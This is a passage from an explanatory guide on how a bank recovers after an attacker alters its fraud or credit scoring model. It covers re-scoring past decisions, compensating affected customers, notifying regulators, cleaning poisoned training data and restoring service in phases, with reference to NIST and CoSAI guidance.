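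Re-scoring only a small sample can easily miss altered scores. If the attacker altered 20 of a day's 100,000 scores, a random sample of 500 payments from that day has less than a 10% chance of including one. Re-scoring all of the roughly 18 million payments from six months would cost less than $500 at Jev's price.

The bank should then compare that date with its change and login records. A difference that first appears on 3 March is easier to explain if an engineer deployed new code on 2 March. If the records leave a gap, the bank should assume the attack began on the earliest plausible date, since checking too many decisions is usually less harmful than missing people the attack affected.

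NIST says that estimating the size of an incident is one of the hardest parts of incident response. It advises looking beyond the systems already known to be affected, because a superficial search can miss an attacker who is still active elsewhere. If a dishonest worker supplied labels for the fraud model, the bank should check every other model trained on that worker's labels. If the problem was in a gateway, the bank should check every scorer that used it.

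### Correcting decisions already made

Restoring the scorer changes only future scores. Stolen money is already gone, rejected borrowers may have gone elsewhere, and other systems may have copied the false score into their own records. For instance, a falsely low fraud score might have helped a thief's account qualify for higher payment limits, which will remain until someone lowers them.

The guidance is mostly about repairing systems. NIST describes recovery as restoring the affected assets and operations. CoSAI's recovery procedures cover restoring the service, monitoring it, communicating with users and keeping the business running. Neither includes a separate step for reviewing the decisions the system made, which may be the largest task after an attack on a scorer.

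The fifth step is therefore to score the affected cases again and compare the action the bank took with the one it should have taken.

| Action taken | Action with the trusted score | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hold or block | Investigate, try to recover the money and repay the victim |
| Block | Release | Offer to make the payment now and cover the cost of the delay |
| Hold | Release | Check whether the false score influenced the reviewer |
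| Any | The same | Correct the stored score |

The bank must use each record as it stood on the day of the decision, with the thresholds in force at the time. Today's record may include a fraud complaint made after the decision. The trusted score is only an estimate, so a new score of 0.95 is a good reason to investigate a released payment, but it doesn't prove that the customer or the recipient did anything wrong.

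Some decisions are harder to reverse. Suppose a false credit score led a borrower to pay 7% instead of 6.5% on a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years. That adds about $100 a month, or about $36,000 over the term. Correcting the score does not change the signed contract, so the lender has to change the rate or compensate the borrower.

Where places were limited, correcting one decision may harm somebody else. An employer that finds it wrongly rejected an applicant can't fairly dismiss the honest person who got the job. A funding agency that wrongly rejected proposals could leave the existing grants in place and fund those proposals from its next budget, although later applicants would have less money to compete for.

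### Telling people and repairing the data

The sixth step is to inform and compensate the people affected. Victims of stolen payments usually find out for themselves, but someone refused a loan has no way to know that the score was false. An operator that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly from theft victims. It should contact everyone whose decision changed, explain the error in plain words and offer a correction without making them prove their case.

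People told promptly about a wrong score may still be able to act on the news. When Equifax's coding error produced wrong credit scores in 2022, lenders learned of it about six weeks after the repair. By then, some borrowers could already have accepted worse terms. An early warning that certain scores might be wrong would have let lenders check them before signing, though it would also have worried many people whose scores were correct.

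Operators may also have to notify regulators. CoSAI considers an attack on a model's integrity to be a breach, but reporting duties differ between countries, industries and American states. Many of the laws it lists concern personal data, which an altered score may not leak, so operators need legal advice on whether a duty applies. NIST recommends arranging in advance how to reach affected parties, and telling the public what the organisation is doing to recover and prevent a repeat.

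The last step is to clean the training data, since the bank could otherwise train the same fault into its next model. CoSAI recommends removing poisoned data and retraining from a trusted baseline. It also stresses tracking which users' inputs enter the training data, because without that record the bank can't find all the examples that came from an attacker.

The bank should correct the labels that its investigators have checked and leave out payments whose labels remain doubtful. These include honest payments that the bank blocked because of false scores, which may have no reliable outcome. Deleting every payment from the affected period would be simpler, but it would discard useful information about recent fraud. An attack that lasted 5.5 days at 20 payments a day left only about 110 false scores among 550,000 payments. The same corrections and exclusions apply to any other model that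 used the false scores as facts or labels.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases. The bank could first run the retrained model without letting it decide anything, then allow automatic releases up to $200 while re-scoring 10% of payments each night. If the attacker came back and altered 20 payments a day, the bank would lose about $4,600 on average before noticing, compared with $110,000 under the original cap and sampling rate. The bank could then raise the cap gradually as more complaints and other outcomes arrived.
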